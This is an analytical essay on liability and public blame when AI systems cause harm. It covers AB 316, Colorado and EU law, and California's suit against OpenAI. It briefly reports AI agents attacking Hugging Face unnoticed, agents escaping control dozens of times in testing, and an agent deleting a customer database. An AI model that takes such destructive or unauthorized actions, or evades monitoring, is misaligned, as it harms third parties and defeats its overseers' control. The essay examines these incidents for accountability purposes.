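When a patient in the UnitedHealth case complains that the algorithm overruled her doctor, investigators could follow up by counting how often the human reviewers departed from the tool's prediction. If they almost never did, the reviewers may have had little real authority, and blaming them alone would put them in Elish's crumple zone. If they often did, UnitedHealth's account would look stronger.

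Blaming an AI can draw attention away from the institution behind it, as the scapegoating view predicts, but this doesn't always happen. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports that people held a hospital more responsible, and said they would be more likely to complain or sue, when an AI was involved in a patient's harm than when a physician had acted alone. The reaction was weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two preregistered experiments on representative US samples about judges who received advice from an algorithm. They found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected, whether or not the judge followed the advice. Some mock jurors, however, moved an AI's share of the fault to its user or victim, a pattern known as blame leakage.

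Killoran and Park argue well against dismissing public blame altogether, but they don't test whether their three kinds of blame match three kinds of failure. There is reason to doubt that they do, because people in Joo's experiment blamed an AI more when it had a name and hobbies, which had nothing to do with what went wrong. Public anger also depends on how bad the outcome was and how reporters described it. The scheme covers only blame directed at AI, so it leaves out the many onlookers who blamed Crane.

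Researchers could test whether the public's complaints about lost control are evidence of what happened by studying failures whose causes independent investigators have already established. A team that didn't know those causes would classify the complaints. If complaints about lost control were more common in cases where nobody could intervene, companies would have good reason to use them as evidence. Until then, such complaints are more useful for choosing what to investigate than for determining what happened.

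### Rules that limit the excuses

Legislators have begun to limit how far defendants can shift blame to AI. In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 316, which covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and bars them from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts gives the rule's effective date as 1 January 2026 and describes the rule as narrow.

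The California law is narrow because it removes one defense without making anyone liable. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If a car-rental business had sued in California over the bookings it lost in the PocketOS deletion, neither Anysphere nor Crane's company could have avoided liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself. Anysphere could still have argued that the stray token was the real problem, and Crane that he couldn't have known what the token did.

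Even if jurors are not allowed to excuse a company on the ground that its AI acted alone, they must divide fault among the remaining people and companies, so blame leakage is still possible.

Colorado has focused on dividing responsibility between AI developers and deployers. Its 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave them separate duties to protect people from discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A 2026 rule divides fault between them. This makes it harder for either to avoid responsibility by blaming the other, but someone still has to decide each one's share of the fault, which mock jurors did inconsistently. The 2024 law also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because deleting a database isn't the kind of decision it covered.

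The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't negligent. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective.

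The directive also limits how far manufacturers can shift blame. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party, such as another user, contributed to the harm, but it can pay less if the injured person was at fault. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes. A business like PocketOS therefore could not have used the directive to recover the value of its customer records.

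### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices, and of deceiving the public about the attack and similar incidents. The case is largely about OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

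California claims that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In support, the state alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

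According to the AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says it is working to address misaligned activity by its models and argues that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab".

The reply could help either side. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But OpenAI should also have expected a problem that common. Courts can find that a whole industry has been too lax, so following industry practice isn't a complete defence.

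The figure of 80 incidents is also hard to interpret without dates and details. An agent breaking out of its test environment in May would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen July's attack, while an agent harmlessly ignoring an instruction would be weaker evidence. Incidents after July would be no evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. After the attack, Bonta called it foreseeable, and Amazon's anonymous employee said the same of the Kiro outage after it happened, so hindsight bias may have affected both judgments. Written warnings from OpenAI's staff before July would be much more convincing.

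Evidence about monitoring depends less on whether OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The court can examine which alerts existed, who received them and how quickly anyone could have stopped the agents. A company that couldn't predict an agent's exact method might still be careless if nobody was monitoring the agent.

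AB 316 may have little effect here. It concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not the state of California. OpenAI's reported reply also doesn't rely on claiming that its agents acted on their own.

### What a verdict tells engineers

If California wins, engineers will learn that a court found OpenAI broke the law, but they may not learn which change would have stopped the agents. A court deciding a negligence claim considers whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so contributed to the harm. Engineers also want to know how much each possible change would reduce the chance of another failure.

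Shares of fault are especially easy to misread. They determine how the damages are divided, not what share of losses each repair would prevent. Suppose a jury found Crane's company 60% at fault for the PocketOS deletion and Railway 40%. Either a narrower token or a delay on deletions would still have prevented the whole loss.

A company can also win its case and still need to fix its product. If a court decided that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, Anthropic might owe nothing, but the model could still delete another customer's volume. Anthropic would also find it harder to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable. Strict liability creates a different problem, because a court can find a product defective without identifying the decision that made it so.

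Lawsuits can still help engineers by bringing out evidence. A court can order a company to hand over test results, warnings and drafts that it would never publish. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", so a trial might reveal much more, though a settlement might reveal nothing.

Like the threat of dismissal, the prospect of a lawsuit can make engineers less candid in writing. US courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, so a company can add peer review after an outage without admitting that it should have had it before. But no such general rule protects the document that explains why the company needed the repair.
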